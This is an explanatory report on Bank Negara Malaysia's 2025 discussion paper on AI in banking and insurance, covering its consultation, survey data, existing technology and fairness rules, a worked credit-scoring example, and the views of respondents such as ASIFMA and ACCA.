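# Bank Negara Malaysia's 2025 discussion paper on artificial intelligence in the financial sector

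## What the discussion paper is and how the consultation worked

Bank Negara Malaysia (BNM) is Malaysia's central bank and also supervises the country's banks, insurers and payment firms. On 5 August 2025 it published *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Financial Sector*, a non-binding discussion paper about how these firms were using artificial intelligence (AI), its risks, and whether the existing rules were enough. BNM judged the rules broadly adequate for AI as firms then used it, and asked firms to build responsible AI principles, such as fairness and accountability, into their own processes. It took comments on the paper until 17 October 2025.

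### Where a discussion paper stands in BNM's rule-making

BNM refers to the firms it addresses collectively as "financial service providers" (FSPs). According to the law firm Skrine, in *Bank Negara issues Exposure Draft on Complaints Handling*, the term in an October 2024 draft rule covered banks, Islamic banks, insurers, takaful operators (providers of Islamic insurance), development financial institutions (lenders with a public-policy purpose) and certain issuers of electronic money.

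Rules for these firms usually pass through several documents. In a discussion paper, BNM sets out its thinking on a subject and asks questions, but does not yet propose rule text. An exposure draft contains the proposed text. A policy document contains the final text, which the firms it covers must follow.

The time between these stages varies widely. BNM published a discussion paper on licensing digital insurers on 4 January 2022 and an exposure draft by 25 November that year, according to Skrine's *Bank Negara seeks feedback on proposed framework for Digital Insurers* (2022). Responsibility mapping, which assigns each function of a bank to a named senior manager who answers for it, took far longer. BNM published its discussion paper on 23 February 2018, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia issues discussion paper on responsibility mapping* (2018). Skrine's *Bank Negara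 issues policy document on Responsibility Mapping* dates the policy document to 29 December 2023 and its entry into force to 1 January 2026. The process therefore took nearly eight years. The August 2025 discussion paper gives little indication of when binding rules on AI might arrive, and it does not commit BNM to writing any.

### RMiT, the main existing rule on technology

The most relevant of the existing rules that BNM called broadly adequate was Risk Management in Technology (RMiT), its policy document on technology and cyber risk. The version in force when the discussion paper appeared dated from June 2023. It ran to 67 pages and covered governance, technology risk, technology operations, cybersecurity, audit, and staff awareness and training, according to IFN Fintech, a news service on Islamic financial technology. It applied to conventional and Islamic banks, insurers, takaful operators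 and holders of electronic money licences. BNM revised it on 28 November 2025, six weeks after the consultation closed.

The revised text, which the compliance publisher Secure Controls Framework reproduces, shows how such a rule works. BNM marks each provision "S" for standard or "G" for guidance. Firms must comply with standards, and BNM can take action against those that do not, as well as their directors, officers and employees. Guidance is advice that BNM encourages firms to adopt. A firm's board must decide how much technology risk the firm will accept, and must approve technology and cybersecurity plans covering at least three years. It must also require senior managers to keep demonstrating that their risk assessments of critical systems and emerging technology are robust. If BNM finds serious weaknesses, it can order an outside review or make the firm hold more capital.

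These duties apply whether or not the technology is AI. *Bank Negara Malaysia's Discussion Paper*, by the law firm Halim Hong & Quek (HHQ), describes RMiT as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. Under this approach, firms must manage the risks of whatever technology they use, but BNM does not tell them which kinds of AI they may put into their services. Cloud computing is a partial exception, because BNM amended RMiT some years ago to add closer oversight of it. HHQ suggests that BNM could add a chapter on AI in the same way, but acknowledges that BNM's paper did not expressly propose sector rules on AI.

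### The launch

BNM released the paper on the opening day of MyFintech Week, a conference in Kuala Lumpur that it hosted with the Securities Commission Malaysia and three other bodies. In his opening speech, *Ideate, innovate, co-create* (2025), the governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, devoted one sentence to the paper, saying that it outlined BNM's "regulatory and developmental approach", including priority areas for industry-led collaboration and for responsible adoption of AI.

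Along with the AI paper, Ghaffour promised an exposure draft on open finance, under which customers can permit firms to share their financial data with one another, and a discussion paper on asset tokenisation, the representation of assets as digital tokens. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia issues exposure draft on open finance* (2025) reports that BNM issued the open finance draft on 18 November 2025 with requirements ready for comment. Open finance was a stage ahead of AI, since the AI paper contained only views and questions.

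The discussion paper explains its purpose more fully, in a passage that the Malaysian newspaper The Sun quoted at length on the day the paper was released. BNM wanted feedback on its position on responsible innovation, its proposed regulatory approach and the role of industry guidelines, and its plans for encouraging AI development. It hoped AI would be adopted in ways that improved outcomes for consumers while keeping the risks to them and to the stability of the financial system under control.

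Some coverage made the paper sound closer to regulation than it was. The personal finance site RinggitPlus headlined its report *Bank Negara Is Regulating AI In Finance* and referred to a new rulebook. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported that the central bank had announced a regulation framework for AI. The law firms described the paper more accurately. HHQ called it non-binding, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence* described it as exploratory and a way to open a dialogue.

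### The working definition of AI

Malaysia had no general AI statute to supply a definition, so BNM adopted a definition for the paper. In that definition, which HHQ quotes in full, AI is the use of "advanced computer systems" that can process and analyse large volumes of data and perform "tasks that traditionally require human intelligence". BNM gave two examples of such tasks, generating content and making predictions that help people decide.

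The definition is broad, covering both a chatbot that drafts letters and a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It is also vague. BNM set no threshold for "advanced" or "large volumes", so a bank could reasonably wonder whether the definition covers the statistical scorecards it has used for decades. This vagueness does little harm in a paper that imposes no duties, but it would matter a good deal in a binding rule. HHQ explains that too broad a definition would burden low-risk tools with unnecessary controls, while too narrow a definition would miss unusual but risky uses. BNM left the scope open and asked about it in its first consultation question.

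### What the AI Survey 2024 found

BNM based its picture of the industry on interviews with selected firms during 2024 and on a survey of the whole sector, the AI Survey 2024. The survey drew 120 responses, according to Annette Rowena (2025), in *6 Out of 10 Financial Firms Are Betting on AI*, an article for Fintech News Malaysia. (The Sun printed 1,207, probably the number 120 run together with a footnote mark.)

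In 2024, 71% of banks and development financial institutions had at least one AI application, up from 56% in 2023. Among insurers and takaful operators, the share rose from 58% to 77%. The sentence The Sun quoted from the paper shows that 56% was the 2023 level for banks and development financial institutions, though Rowena and Tech Wire Asia both misread it as the growth rate. More than 60% of banks and insurers called AI a strategic priority for the next one to three years, and over half of respondents agreed that it could create significant new value for their organisations and for consumers.

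Firms had the most AI projects in customer analytics and marketing, Rowena reports, but most of these were in limited deployment. Fully deployed systems were most common in internal operations, where firms used AI to streamline and automate their own processes. Other uses included fraud detection, anti-money-laundering checks, customer service, and malware defence. No respondent had fully deployed AI to manage capital and liquidity or to review and process insurance claims. According to HHQ, most uses supported a firm's internal business and few were products that earned revenue. BNM wrote that most applications in development or due soon would "augment rather than replace human decision-making".

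Firms were even more careful with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They prioritised internal uses, such as chatbots that answer employees' questions and tools that help new staff settle in. Banks rated even internal generative AI as riskier than older kinds of AI. Only one firm in five said its senior leaders used generative tools in their own work. Firms were also centralising how they managed AI. More than a third had tied AI to an institution-wide strategy, and over a quarter had set up a dedicated AI centre.

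In the headline percentages, a bank with one chatbot for its staff counts the same as a bank with fifty models, several of which might help decide who gets a loan. The percentages are not weighted by the size of the firm, the number of customers affected or the harm an error could do. The number of responses is also small. If the 120 responses had been split evenly between banks and insurers, one firm changing its answer would have moved its group's figure by 1.7 percentage points. Business Today's *BNM Calls Banks To Put AI On The Board Agenda* (2026) put adoption above 70% in July 2026, so it is unclear whether adoption had changed since the survey.

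This weakness matters for BNM's regulatory position because BNM wrote that it might step up supervision if AI risks became more material. Its example, quoted in The Sun, was widespread use of AI "in critical functions or to replace human decision making". A count of firms with at least one application doesn't measure either kind of use. The share could reach 100% with every system confined to the back office, or stay at 71% while a few large banks let models make their lending decisions. The figures by function are a closer measure, and in 2024 they supported BNM's view that firms were mostly keeping AI out of the highest-stakes decisions.

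### The consultation

The consultation ran from 5 August to 17 October 2025. Tech Wire Asia reported that respondents emailed their answers to a dedicated address, with the name of the institution or individual in the subject line. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, BNM sought responses from financial service providers, industry associations, technology suppliers and other interested parties. Members of the public could also respond.

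BNM asked 18 questions. The reply from the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2025), a regional trade body with more than 150 member firms, lists all of them. The accountancy body ACCA answered seven, and its *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Financial Sector* (2025) repeats those seven with only trivial differences in wording.

Questions 1 to 4 deal with definition and engagement. BNM asked whether the financial sector needs its own formal definition of AI, how often to consult firms, and how they expected AI to develop over three to five years. It also asked which indicators would help it "better assess AI adoption, maturity and impact", so it evidently wanted a better measure than the number of firms with one application.

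In questions 5 to 9, BNM asked whether it had missed any benefits or risks of AI, which ones deserved more attention in the next year or two, and what firms were already doing to protect themselves and their customers.

Questions 10 to 13 matter most for future rules. BNM asked whether the technology-neutral framework was "broadly sufficient" for AI at this stage, and which risks, if any, needed specific regulation. It asked firms where they needed clearer guidance, which policy document was concerned, and why. It also asked for views on guidelines written by the industry and on lessons from regulators abroad.

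The last five questions, on innovation and collaboration, cover promising but unexplored uses of AI, joint work between firms, and improvements to BNM's regulatory sandbox. The sandbox lets firms test new products under supervision when existing rules would otherwise hinder them.

The way BNM framed the questions probably influenced the answers. Question 10 invited respondents to agree with a view BNM had already stated, and many of them were firms with an interest in avoiding new rules. Five of the 18 questions are about the respondent's own organisation: what it has done about AI risks, how it plans to protect consumers, what it has encountered abroad, which uses it wants to explore, and whether it would join knowledge-sharing sessions. These questions suit a bank or a trade body. A borrower turned down by an automated system could also have responded, but could have answered few of the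 questions from that experience.

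## What the central bank expects of banks and insurers

### Why BNM considers the existing rules adequate

BNM's central claim is that its existing technology-neutral rules were broadly adequate for AI as firms used it in 2025. It based this claim on the principles of parity, proportionality and neutrality. As quoted by Tech Wire Asia, the paper defines parity as regulating activities with "the same types of risks" in the same way, and proportionality as matching requirements and the intensity of supervision to "the materiality and likelihood of risks". Neutrality means favouring no technology over another.

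BNM states these principles only briefly, but a serious case can be made for them. A customer wrongly refused a loan suffers the same loss whether a loan officer, an old statistical scorecard or a neural network made the decision. If BNM regulated only the neural network, a bank could avoid the rule by going back to the scorecard, and the customer would be no better off. A rule about one kind of model would also soon be out of date, whereas a duty to treat customers fairly would still apply to whatever replaced that model. And uniform AI requirements would be as demanding for a staff chatbot as for a lending model.

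BNM also had many rules to rely on. The November 2025 revision of RMiT, its policy on technology risk, lists 19 other documents that firms must read alongside it, as the text reproduced by Secure Controls Framework shows. These cover subjects including outsourcing, new products, operational risk, customer information and the fair treatment of consumers. All but one predate the discussion paper.

BNM wrote that AI "may introduce new risks that are not adequately addressed" by the current framework, and that it might then explore new requirements. It gave widespread use of AI in critical functions or in place of human decisions as an example of a trigger, but set no figure for it, so a firm cannot tell how close the industry is to it. According to The Sun, BNM was monitoring five technological developments to shape its future approach. Eleven months later, in July 2026, Ghaffour (2026), in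 *Advancing banking, governance and financial innovation in Malaysia and Asia*, told bankers that BNM's stance was still "anchored in proportionality, parity and technology neutrality".

Parity works best when AI creates risks of a familiar type. How far the existing rules reach therefore depends on what can go wrong.

### The risks BNM names

BNM's example of unfairness comes from credit underwriting, the decision whether to lend to someone and at what price. According to HHQ's summary, a model trained on flawed or unrepresentative data could exclude vulnerable groups or price them out. A bank's records show how its past borrowers repaid, so a model trained on them has little data on the kinds of people the bank used to turn away. If the model rates these people as risky, they get no loan and can't build the repayment record that would improve their rating. HHQ points out that digital banks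 are meant to serve people whom other banks neglect, who often have weak or inconsistent credit histories.

Model risk is the risk that a model produces a wrong output and someone acts on it. Causes include poor training data and hallucination, in which a generative model generates false statements in fluent prose. If an insurer's chatbot generates a false statement that a policy excludes flood damage, a claims handler might refuse a valid claim. Having a person make the final decision prevents this only if that person checks the chatbot's output.

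BNM also described a risk to the financial system as a whole. Many firms may build on the same foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own uses) or train on the same data, which BNM wrote "may introduce or amplify interconnections among FSPs". HHQ explains that firms have few reliable AI products to choose from, and that firms using the same ones may react in the same way at the same time during a crisis. If several banks' models responded similarly to the same bad news, the banks might all cut lending to the same industry in the same week and make its troubles worse. An outage at a shared supplier can also stop many firms at once. In its reply to the consultation, ACCA lists the paper's system-wide weaknesses as dependence on a few outside providers, market correlations, cyber risk, and problems with models, data and governance.

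Rules that apply firm by firm are poorly suited to this danger. A bank can vet its vendor carefully and still not know that six competitors have chosen the same one. BNM can see this overlap only if it asks all firms which models and suppliers they use.

Cyberattacks are the most familiar risk. AI can give attackers new ways in, and the number depends on how the firm has set up the system. A chatbot with access to customer accounts exposes much more than one that only drafts letters, because anyone who can manipulate it has a route to those accounts. ASIFMA, citing numbered sections of the paper, adds deepfakes, phishing, identity theft, dependence on a single vendor and inconsistent methods of testing AI systems. On the wider problem of online fraud, ACCA cites losses in Malaysia of RM1.57 billion (about US$373 million) in 2024, up 29% in a year, but does not estimate how much of this involved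 AI.

BNM wrote its Risk Management in Technology (RMiT) policy to deal with cyberattacks and service failures, so its claim that the policy is adequate is more convincing for those risks than for biased data or models that fail together.

### Governance and accountability

BNM asks firms to strengthen oversight across the AI life cycle, from the decision to use a system through testing and deployment to its retirement. It asks them to do this by building seven responsible AI principles into their processes: fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, explainability, reliability and security. HHQ notes that BNM's existing rules do not incorporate these principles. The principles are not binding, but several overlap with binding duties, so a firm that ignored the paper would still have to do part of what BNM asks.

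The principles are general. There is no test or threshold for any of them in HHQ's summary or ACCA's reply. ACCA asked BNM to explain how firms should put fairness, accountability and transparency into practice.

RMiT already requires much of the governance. A board must identify who owns technology risks and make sure the firm tracks indicators of emerging ones. It must assign technology oversight to a committee of directors, at least one of whom has technology experience. The board's audit committee must ensure that technology auditors are competent and that the firm promptly fixes the weaknesses they find. Senior managers are primarily responsible for managing the risks day to day. A bank that applies these arrangements to its AI projects already has much of the oversight BNM wants.

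The timing of the arrangements suits AI less well. Under RMiT, boards must ensure that the firm reviews its technology policies at least once every three years. An AI model can deteriorate much faster, because customers change their behaviour or the vendor changes the software. A firm following the life-cycle principle would test its models more often than it reviews its policies, but must choose the interval itself.

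Accountability means that a person answers for what an AI system does. Ghaffour said in the July 2026 speech, "Responsibility cannot be delegated to an algorithm." He had said at a financial crime conference in November 2025 that technology could not replace human judgment and accountability (Sarawak Tribune, 2025).

BNM's policy on responsibility mapping gives this principle force. It applies to banks, insurers and takaful operators, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia issues policy document on responsibility mapping* (2024). Skrine explains that the senior manager assigned to each function must answer for their own conduct and for the staff under them. A bank therefore has to work out who is in charge of a lending model, and cannot defend a bad lending decision by saying that nobody was. It could be the head of lending, who uses the model; the head of technology, who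 runs it; or the chief risk officer, who approved it.

### Risk management and customer data

Under the principles of reliability and security, firms must identify and control the risks of an AI system. Existing rules cover this expectation most fully, especially when the system comes from an outside provider. BNM's outsourcing policy covers checks on service providers, service agreements, data confidentiality and planning for disruptions, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia issues policy document on outsourcing* (2019). A later version, from October 2019, has separate sections on outsourcing outside Malaysia and on cloud services, according to Google Cloud's customer guide, *Bank Negara*. Both sections matter for AI because a bank may well use a vendor's model through a cloud service in another country.

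The controls are better at catching outages than wrong outputs from a system that is running normally. RMiT, for instance, defines a critical system as one whose failure could significantly impair a firm's services, finances, reputation or legal compliance. A payment system clearly qualifies because an outage could do this, but a credit-scoring model is harder to classify because it is unclear whether rejecting creditworthy borrowers counts as failure when the model is still running.

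Proportionality implies that firms should sort their AI uses by risk and control the riskier ones more tightly, which is known as risk tiering. BNM did not define the tiers. ACCA asked it to give examples of high-risk and lower-risk uses and to say when a person must be involved. Until BNM provides this guidance, two banks can put the same model in different tiers and both believe they are being proportionate.

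A separate binding policy covers how firms handle customer information and when they may disclose it. Bank Negara Malaysia (2023) defined a customer to include a person who "may be intending to use" a financial service, so someone who applies for a loan and does not get it counts as a customer. The policy also makes the board fully accountable for any responsibilities it delegates to a committee. It does not address BNM's concern about poor data, because a firm can keep information confidential and still train a model on incomplete or outdated data.

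### Fairness, transparency and explainability

To meet the fairness principle, a firm must ensure that its AI systems do not treat some customers unjustly. A binding policy, Fair Treatment of Financial Consumers, already covers part of this. BNM revised it in March 2024, adding duties on the fair and equitable treatment of vulnerable consumers that took effect on 1 April 2025, according to Skrine's *Bank Negara raises the bar for Financial Services Providers*. Senior managers must build fair treatment into every stage of a product's life. Firms must also identify consumers in vulnerable circumstances and consider consumers' needs when developing products, according to Bernama's *BNM's FTFC Policy Revision To Ensure Fairer Deals For Financial Consumers* (2025).

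These duties give a firm a reason to look for unfairness in its models. But measuring fairness requires a definition precise enough to use in a calculation, and the principle does not include one.

Transparency concerns what the firm tells people. BNM's policy on product transparency and disclosure, issued in December 2024, aims to help consumers make more informed decisions, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *BNM issues policy document on Product Transparency and Disclosure* (2025). A BNM spokesperson said in The Star's *Bank Negara revises policy to strengthen transparency standards for digital platforms* (2026) that disclosure must be timely, clear and simple, and that the information must be accurate, relevant, sufficient, consistent and comparable. These standards suit the price and terms of a loan, but they do not settle whether a bank must tell applicants that a model assessed them.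 One bank could argue that this is relevant information, while another could argue that applicants need only the decision and the terms.

Explainability, the degree to which a firm can say why an AI system produced a given output, has the least obvious counterpart in BNM's existing rules. An auditor may want to know how the model works in general and how the bank tested it, while a rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them and what they could change. A bank might be able to satisfy only one of them, and BNM's principle does not specify which explanation a firm should give to whom.

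In July 2026, Ghaffour treated explainability as an unsolved problem. He said the models with the greatest analytical power are often among the hardest to explain, validate or challenge. He asked how firms could preserve accountability when decisions become harder to explain, and how they could ensure fairness when models keep changing as they learn. He told internal auditors that it was no longer enough to confirm that controls existed, and that the question was whether firms could explain outcomes and challenge decisions. This standard is stricter than requiring a policy on explainability, but he did not define an adequate explanation.

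Ethics is the vaguest of the seven. In the introduction to the revised RMiT, BNM calls for "ethical and responsible use of technology for inclusive growth" but leaves firms to decide what that requires.

### An illustration: a vendor's credit-scoring model

An invented case shows how these rules and principles fit together. A bank buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor and lends to applicants whom the model gives at least an 85% chance of repaying. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 have long credit histories. The model gives 600 of them a 95% chance and the other 200 a 75% chance. The remaining 200 applicants have little credit history. 80% of them would repay, but the model has too little information to tell which ones, so it gives them all an 80% chance and the bank rejects them all.

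Suppose that all these scores are accurate. The model then does well on one common measure of fairness, because a given score means the same thing for every applicant. But it does very badly on another, which compares acceptance rates among applicants who would have repaid. The bank accepts 570 of the 720 such applicants with long histories (79%) and none of the 160 with thin histories.

Existing rules require the bank to have a senior manager who answers for the function that uses the model, and the bank cannot pass that responsibility to the vendor. Since November 2025, it has also had to check all service providers and their subcontractors and monitor vendors continuously, according to PwC's *Revised BNM Risk Management in Technology Policy Document* (2025). The rules also require it to protect the information of all 1,000 applicants, including those it rejects, and to consider vulnerable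 consumers when it designs the loan.

Under the responsible AI principles, the bank would also examine the lending decision itself. It would ask the vendor how many borrowers with little credit history were in the training data, compare results for the two groups, and record why the model rejected each person. The comparison is harder than the invented figures suggest, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. To find out, it might have to lend to a small sample of them and accept some losses.

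BNM has not chosen between the two measures of fairness or said how large a gap between groups is acceptable. People could disagree about whether a thin credit history alone makes someone vulnerable. The principles do not settle whether a rejected applicant can demand a reason or a review by a person, or what a bank should do if its vendor treats the model's workings as a trade secret.

The bank could lower its cut-off to 80%, but it would then lend to all 200 applicants with thin histories, and 40 of them would default. More data, such as records of rent or phone payments, might help the model identify the 160 who would repay, but the bank would need a lawful way to get it. Open finance, in which customers consent to share their data, could provide one. Ghaffour said BNM would introduce it in phases from 2027.

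### Useful applications, the sandbox and shared work

BNM also wanted to encourage AI. It prioritised what it called "win-win-win" uses, which benefit consumers, improve results for firms and serve regulatory aims such as stability and financial inclusion. Tech Wire Asia gives two examples from the paper. Better fraud detection protects customers and raises fewer false alarms. Personal finance tools can analyse data customers have agreed to share and help them understand their finances.

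The scoring model is a harder case because it may cut the bank's losses and support its stability while shutting out people whom BNM wants the financial system to include. The "win-win-win" test favours uses that serve all the interests involved, but gives little help when those interests conflict.

In 2026 Ghaffour said firms had so far concentrated on uses of AI that had value within the firm. He urged them to turn to problems no firm could solve alone, such as scams, fraud and cyber threats. He cited joint work already under way on these by BNM, the police, financial firms and PayNet, Malaysia's payments network operator.

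BNM pointed to its regulatory sandbox for AI products that existing rules would obstruct. According to the law firm HHQ, BNM did not specify which rules might be obstacles, so HHQ gave two examples. Training a model on documents about customers' accounts could breach the secrecy provision of the Financial Services Act 2013. A bank that put AI into its core systems might also depend on a supplier that could not restore service as quickly as BNM requires.

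In both examples, a rule is too strict for the technology. The sandbox is less obviously useful when a rule is too vague. No existing rule forbids the scoring model in the illustration, so the bank would have no regulatory obstacle to resolve in the sandbox, even though it would not know what BNM considered fair.

BNM expected firms to work out some of the missing detail together, and proposed that they develop industry guidelines and best practices for managing and governing AI risks. The Chief Risk Officers' Forum of the Asian Institute of Chartered Bankers, a professional body, had already developed an AI governance framework that included fairness, accountability, transparency and reliability. Bernama's *Malaysian Banking Sector Accelerates AI Adoption For Smarter, Ethical Compliance* describes the framework as an industry-led initiative, supported by BNM, to help banks adopt the technology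 responsibly. Such guidelines can be more practical than a central bank's principles because the people writing them run the systems. But the banks that write them also bear the cost of following them, and BNM cannot enforce them as it enforces a standard in a policy document.

BNM also wanted firms to share what they learned about introducing AI and managing its risks. In its survey, firms with more AI projects were more confident about handling gaps in staff expertise, models that are hard to interpret and uncertainty about regulation, Tech Wire Asia reports. Experience may have made them confident, in which case less experienced firms could learn from them, though confident firms may simply have started more projects. Firms could compare methods for handling some of the common difficulties BNM identified, including poor data and connecting AI to old computer systems, without giving away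 much to competitors.

BNM also proposed a joint effort to attract, train and keep people with AI skills. Ghaffour later said the industry needed people with critical judgment and the ability to govern AI as well as technical skills, and he backed the bankers' institute's training framework. Several of BNM's other expectations depend on skilled staff, since a bank whose staff cannot question a vendor's claims will struggle to oversee the vendor's model.

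Finally, BNM proposed education and financial literacy programmes to help consumers understand how financial firms use AI. Customers who know about deepfakes may be harder to defraud. That knowledge would be less useful to the rejected applicants in the illustration, who could challenge the decision only if the bank told them that a model had made it and gave them a reason.

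## Where respondents agreed and disagreed with the central bank

Only some of the organisations that responded to BNM have published their replies. They include ASIFMA, the trade association for financial firms in Asia; ACCA, the accountancy body; and Napier AI, a compliance software vendor. These three are a small, self-selected sample of the respondents. Rajah & Tann Asia reported that BNM had invited comments widely, but none of the three is a consumer group or a Malaysian bank or insurer. Their replies show what the arguments are, but not how many respondents shared each view.

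### The three respondents and their interests

ASIFMA represents banks, asset managers, law firms and companies that run market infrastructure, and it drew its answers from the members of its AI working group. These firms would bear much of the cost of new rules. Those that operate in several countries also want national rules to match. ASIFMA offered to help BNM design its AI regime and proposed meeting every six months.

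Before replying, ACCA, which has about 258,000 members, held a roundtable with people from universities, the public sector, professional services, finance and industry. It called itself neutral about AI products because it sells none, but it does have an interest in checking them. It told BNM that consumers need more transparency before they will trust AI, and that the audit profession could provide it. It also suggested standardised reports that firms could use to assess how they govern AI. Accountants are the obvious people to prepare or check such reports.

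Napier AI sells software for detecting money laundering. In *AI in Malaysia's financial sector*, written for the company, Bastiman (2025) put Malaysia's spending on financial crime compliance at US$1.95 billion and said AI could save up to US$0.56 billion. The figures come from Napier's own index, and firms would make the savings by buying the kind of product Napier sells.

All three supported BNM's technology-neutral approach as a starting point. All three also recommended working groups and joint pilots, but BNM had given both as examples in its question, so this is weak evidence of a consensus. Their ideas for the regulatory sandbox varied more. ACCA proposed that BNM provide computing power, which small firms struggle to afford, and anonymised data for realistic tests. ASIFMA wanted the sandbox to accommodate agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction).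 Bastiman recommended following the UK Financial Conduct Authority, with which Napier is testing money-laundering detection on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones).

### Whether the existing rules are enough

ASIFMA agreed with BNM that the existing rules were broadly sufficient at this stage. It said its own research had found that rules on outsourcing, technology risk, cybersecurity, conduct and model risk already addressed most of the dangers. It wanted BNM to review those rules with the industry before considering new ones, and to add them only where "absolutely necessary". It also asked for non-binding guidance on four subjects: generative and agentic AI, transparency about training data and outputs, bias, and relations with vendors.

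ACCA also preferred flexible, principles-based regulation, but it called for an AI component in RMiT or a separate supplement, citing BNM's earlier changes to RMiT on cloud computing as a precedent. It argued that firms cannot manage bias with the security and process controls they use for ordinary IT, since a secure model that runs as intended can still treat people unfairly. An auditor may also be unable to establish why a large language model produced a particular output.

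ACCA drew two further reasons from the roundtable. Participants thought that AI risk naturally belonged to a firm's risk committee, but they were unsure who should manage it day to day, which rules applied, and who was responsible for unforeseen risks. They also said that Malaysian subsidiaries of multinational companies increasingly face foreign AI rules. ACCA worried that, without Malaysian guidance for high-risk uses, firms would adopt foreign approaches poorly suited to Malaysia. It urged BNM to settle the details quickly because prolonged uncertainty could delay training and compliance work, especially at smaller firms.

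BNM's policy on fair treatment of consumers, which is separate from RMiT, partly answers ACCA because it already covers unfair outcomes, whatever technology causes them. But firms still lack a method for testing a model for bias. ASIFMA also lists bias as a subject for guidance. ACCA and ASIFMA therefore largely agree that firms need help with bias, but they disagree about whether BNM should be able to enforce the guidance.

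BNM's existing provisions for cloud technology weaken another objection it could raise, that an AI chapter would breach its principle of neutrality. BNM wrote those provisions because it thought the risks of cloud were distinctive enough, and it said it might explore new requirements for AI on similar grounds.

ACCA's proposal for risk tiering needs more work because it labelled high-risk uses unacceptable and moderate or lower-risk uses acceptable. Taken literally, this would forbid AI credit scoring if BNM put it in the high-risk tier. The EU's AI Act, which ACCA recommended as a source of terminology, bans a short list of unacceptable uses but permits other high-risk ones, including credit scoring, under stricter controls.

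ACCA also reported a view from its roundtable that large language models pose greater bias and safety risks because they are harder to explain than other machine learning models. ASIFMA (2026) opposed sorting risks this way in its reply to a consultation on AI guidelines by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. It argued that a simple model may be high-risk if it materially affects clients, while a complex internal tool may be low-risk. This approach fits BNM's principle of parity better. A basic scorecard that decides who gets a mortgage can do more harm than a language model that summarises staff meetings. But if a bank used a language model to decide on mortgages, it would have more trouble checking the decisions. ASIFMA's approach allows for this by accepting a system's characteristics as a secondary factor. BNM could set a system's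 risk tier by its use, then require more testing of opaque models within each tier.

Singapore has since combined industry guidance with supervisory expectations. In March 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a handbook on managing AI risk, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. They are not legally binding, but MAS can consider compliance when it assesses a firm. MAS said its respondents gave "strong support" to a principles-based approach proportionate to risk, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

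Under that approach, firms that want to know exactly how the rules apply to them have to give up some flexibility. In its comments on the Singapore draft, ASIFMA asked for both. It wanted MAS to clarify when a firm is "materially dependent" on AI, but warned against setting a threshold that would restrict firms' own judgment. BNM would face the same two requests if it published an exposure draft.

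### Whether Malaysia needs its own definition of AI

BNM had asked whether the sector needed a formal definition of AI to replace BNM's loose working definition. ASIFMA urged it to adopt the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which a machine-based system counts as AI if it "infers" from its inputs how to produce results such as forecasts, advice, decisions or content. ASIFMA argued that a uniquely Malaysian definition would raise costs for firms working across borders, since a tool could count as AI in one country but not in another. It said such a definition could also make it harder for firms to bring foreign AI systems to Malaysian clients.

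Bastiman wanted a definition of AI specific to the financial sector. She argued that many organisations label simple automation as AI, and that without a common definition firms would interpret the term inconsistently and create loopholes. But she also wanted definitions to match across jurisdictions. BNM could largely meet both requests by adopting the OECD's wording for finance and adding Malaysian examples.

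ACCA did not answer the question about a definition, but in reply to another question it asked BNM to use consistent terminology in supplementary guidance. It suggested that BNM borrow from sources such as the Reserve Bank of India's AI framework, the UK government's AI policy and several international technical standards, and show how its terms correspond to theirs. This would help a firm that already reports to a foreign parent company, even if BNM kept some of its own terms.

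It is harder to decide where ordinary automation ends and AI begins. If a bank rejects every applicant who earns less than RM2,000 a month, a computer that applies this rule is doing ordinary automation, because a person wrote the rule. A statistical scorecard is less clear. A computer may have calculated its weights from thousands of past loans, but the weights then stay fixed and a clerk could add up the score by hand. ASIFMA wanted a definition that excluded non-AI technologies, but the word "infers" in the OECD's definition leaves it unclear whether the scorecard counts as AI.

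Bastiman described AI systems as ones that "learn, adapt, and make data-driven decisions", a definition that would give odd results for a different reason. A vendor might train a neural network once and then freeze it so that the bank can test a stable version. The frozen model might not count as AI under her definition because it no longer adapts, even though it can reject just as many people as before.

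What counts as AI matters only when a regulator imposes a duty on AI alone, which BNM's technology-neutral rules do not do. MAS's draft proposed requiring firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of all AI use. ASIFMA objected to the burden and asked whether a firm should count several AI agents running on one system separately. It also complained that MAS used "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably. If a bank used one language model both to draft marketing emails and to summarise loan applications, the two uses would carry very different risks, and the bank could not tell from a definition of AI whether to list the model or each use in the inventory.

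### Whether to cover internal uses

ASIFMA recommended that BNM apply its AI principles only to customer-facing applications. It argued that this would be practical, reduce unnecessary burdens and match international practice, citing three examples. Singapore's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency cover AI "in the provision of financial products and services". The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2024 circular on generative AI applies to customer-facing applications. South Korea's guideline, according to ASIFMA, excludes internal systems that do not affect customers.

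The examples don't fully support ASIFMA's conclusion. The Hong Kong circular concentrates on customers because it is about consumer protection, but a regulator concerned with whether a bank is sound may have reason to look at other uses too. The Korean exclusion, as ASIFMA described it, is narrower than the one it asked BNM for, since an internal system can affect customers a great deal.

ASIFMA told BNM that firms had mainly deployed AI in internal functions, such as checking customers' identities, opening accounts and detecting fraud. But a fraud model can wrongly block a payment and leave a customer unable to pay the rent, even if the customer never interacts with the model. Credit scoring can also affect applicants, who may never learn that a model assessed them. BNM's principles would cover many of the systems ASIFMA listed as internal if "customer-facing" means that the AI affects the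 customer, but would exclude fraud detection and credit scoring if it means that the customer interacts with the AI.

Bastiman, whose company makes one of these internal tools, said AI in customer service poses different challenges from AI that monitors transactions or scores credit. She wanted a definition that would help regulators identify which tools need closer oversight. It would be better for BNM to ask whether a tool needs closer oversight than whether a customer can see it.

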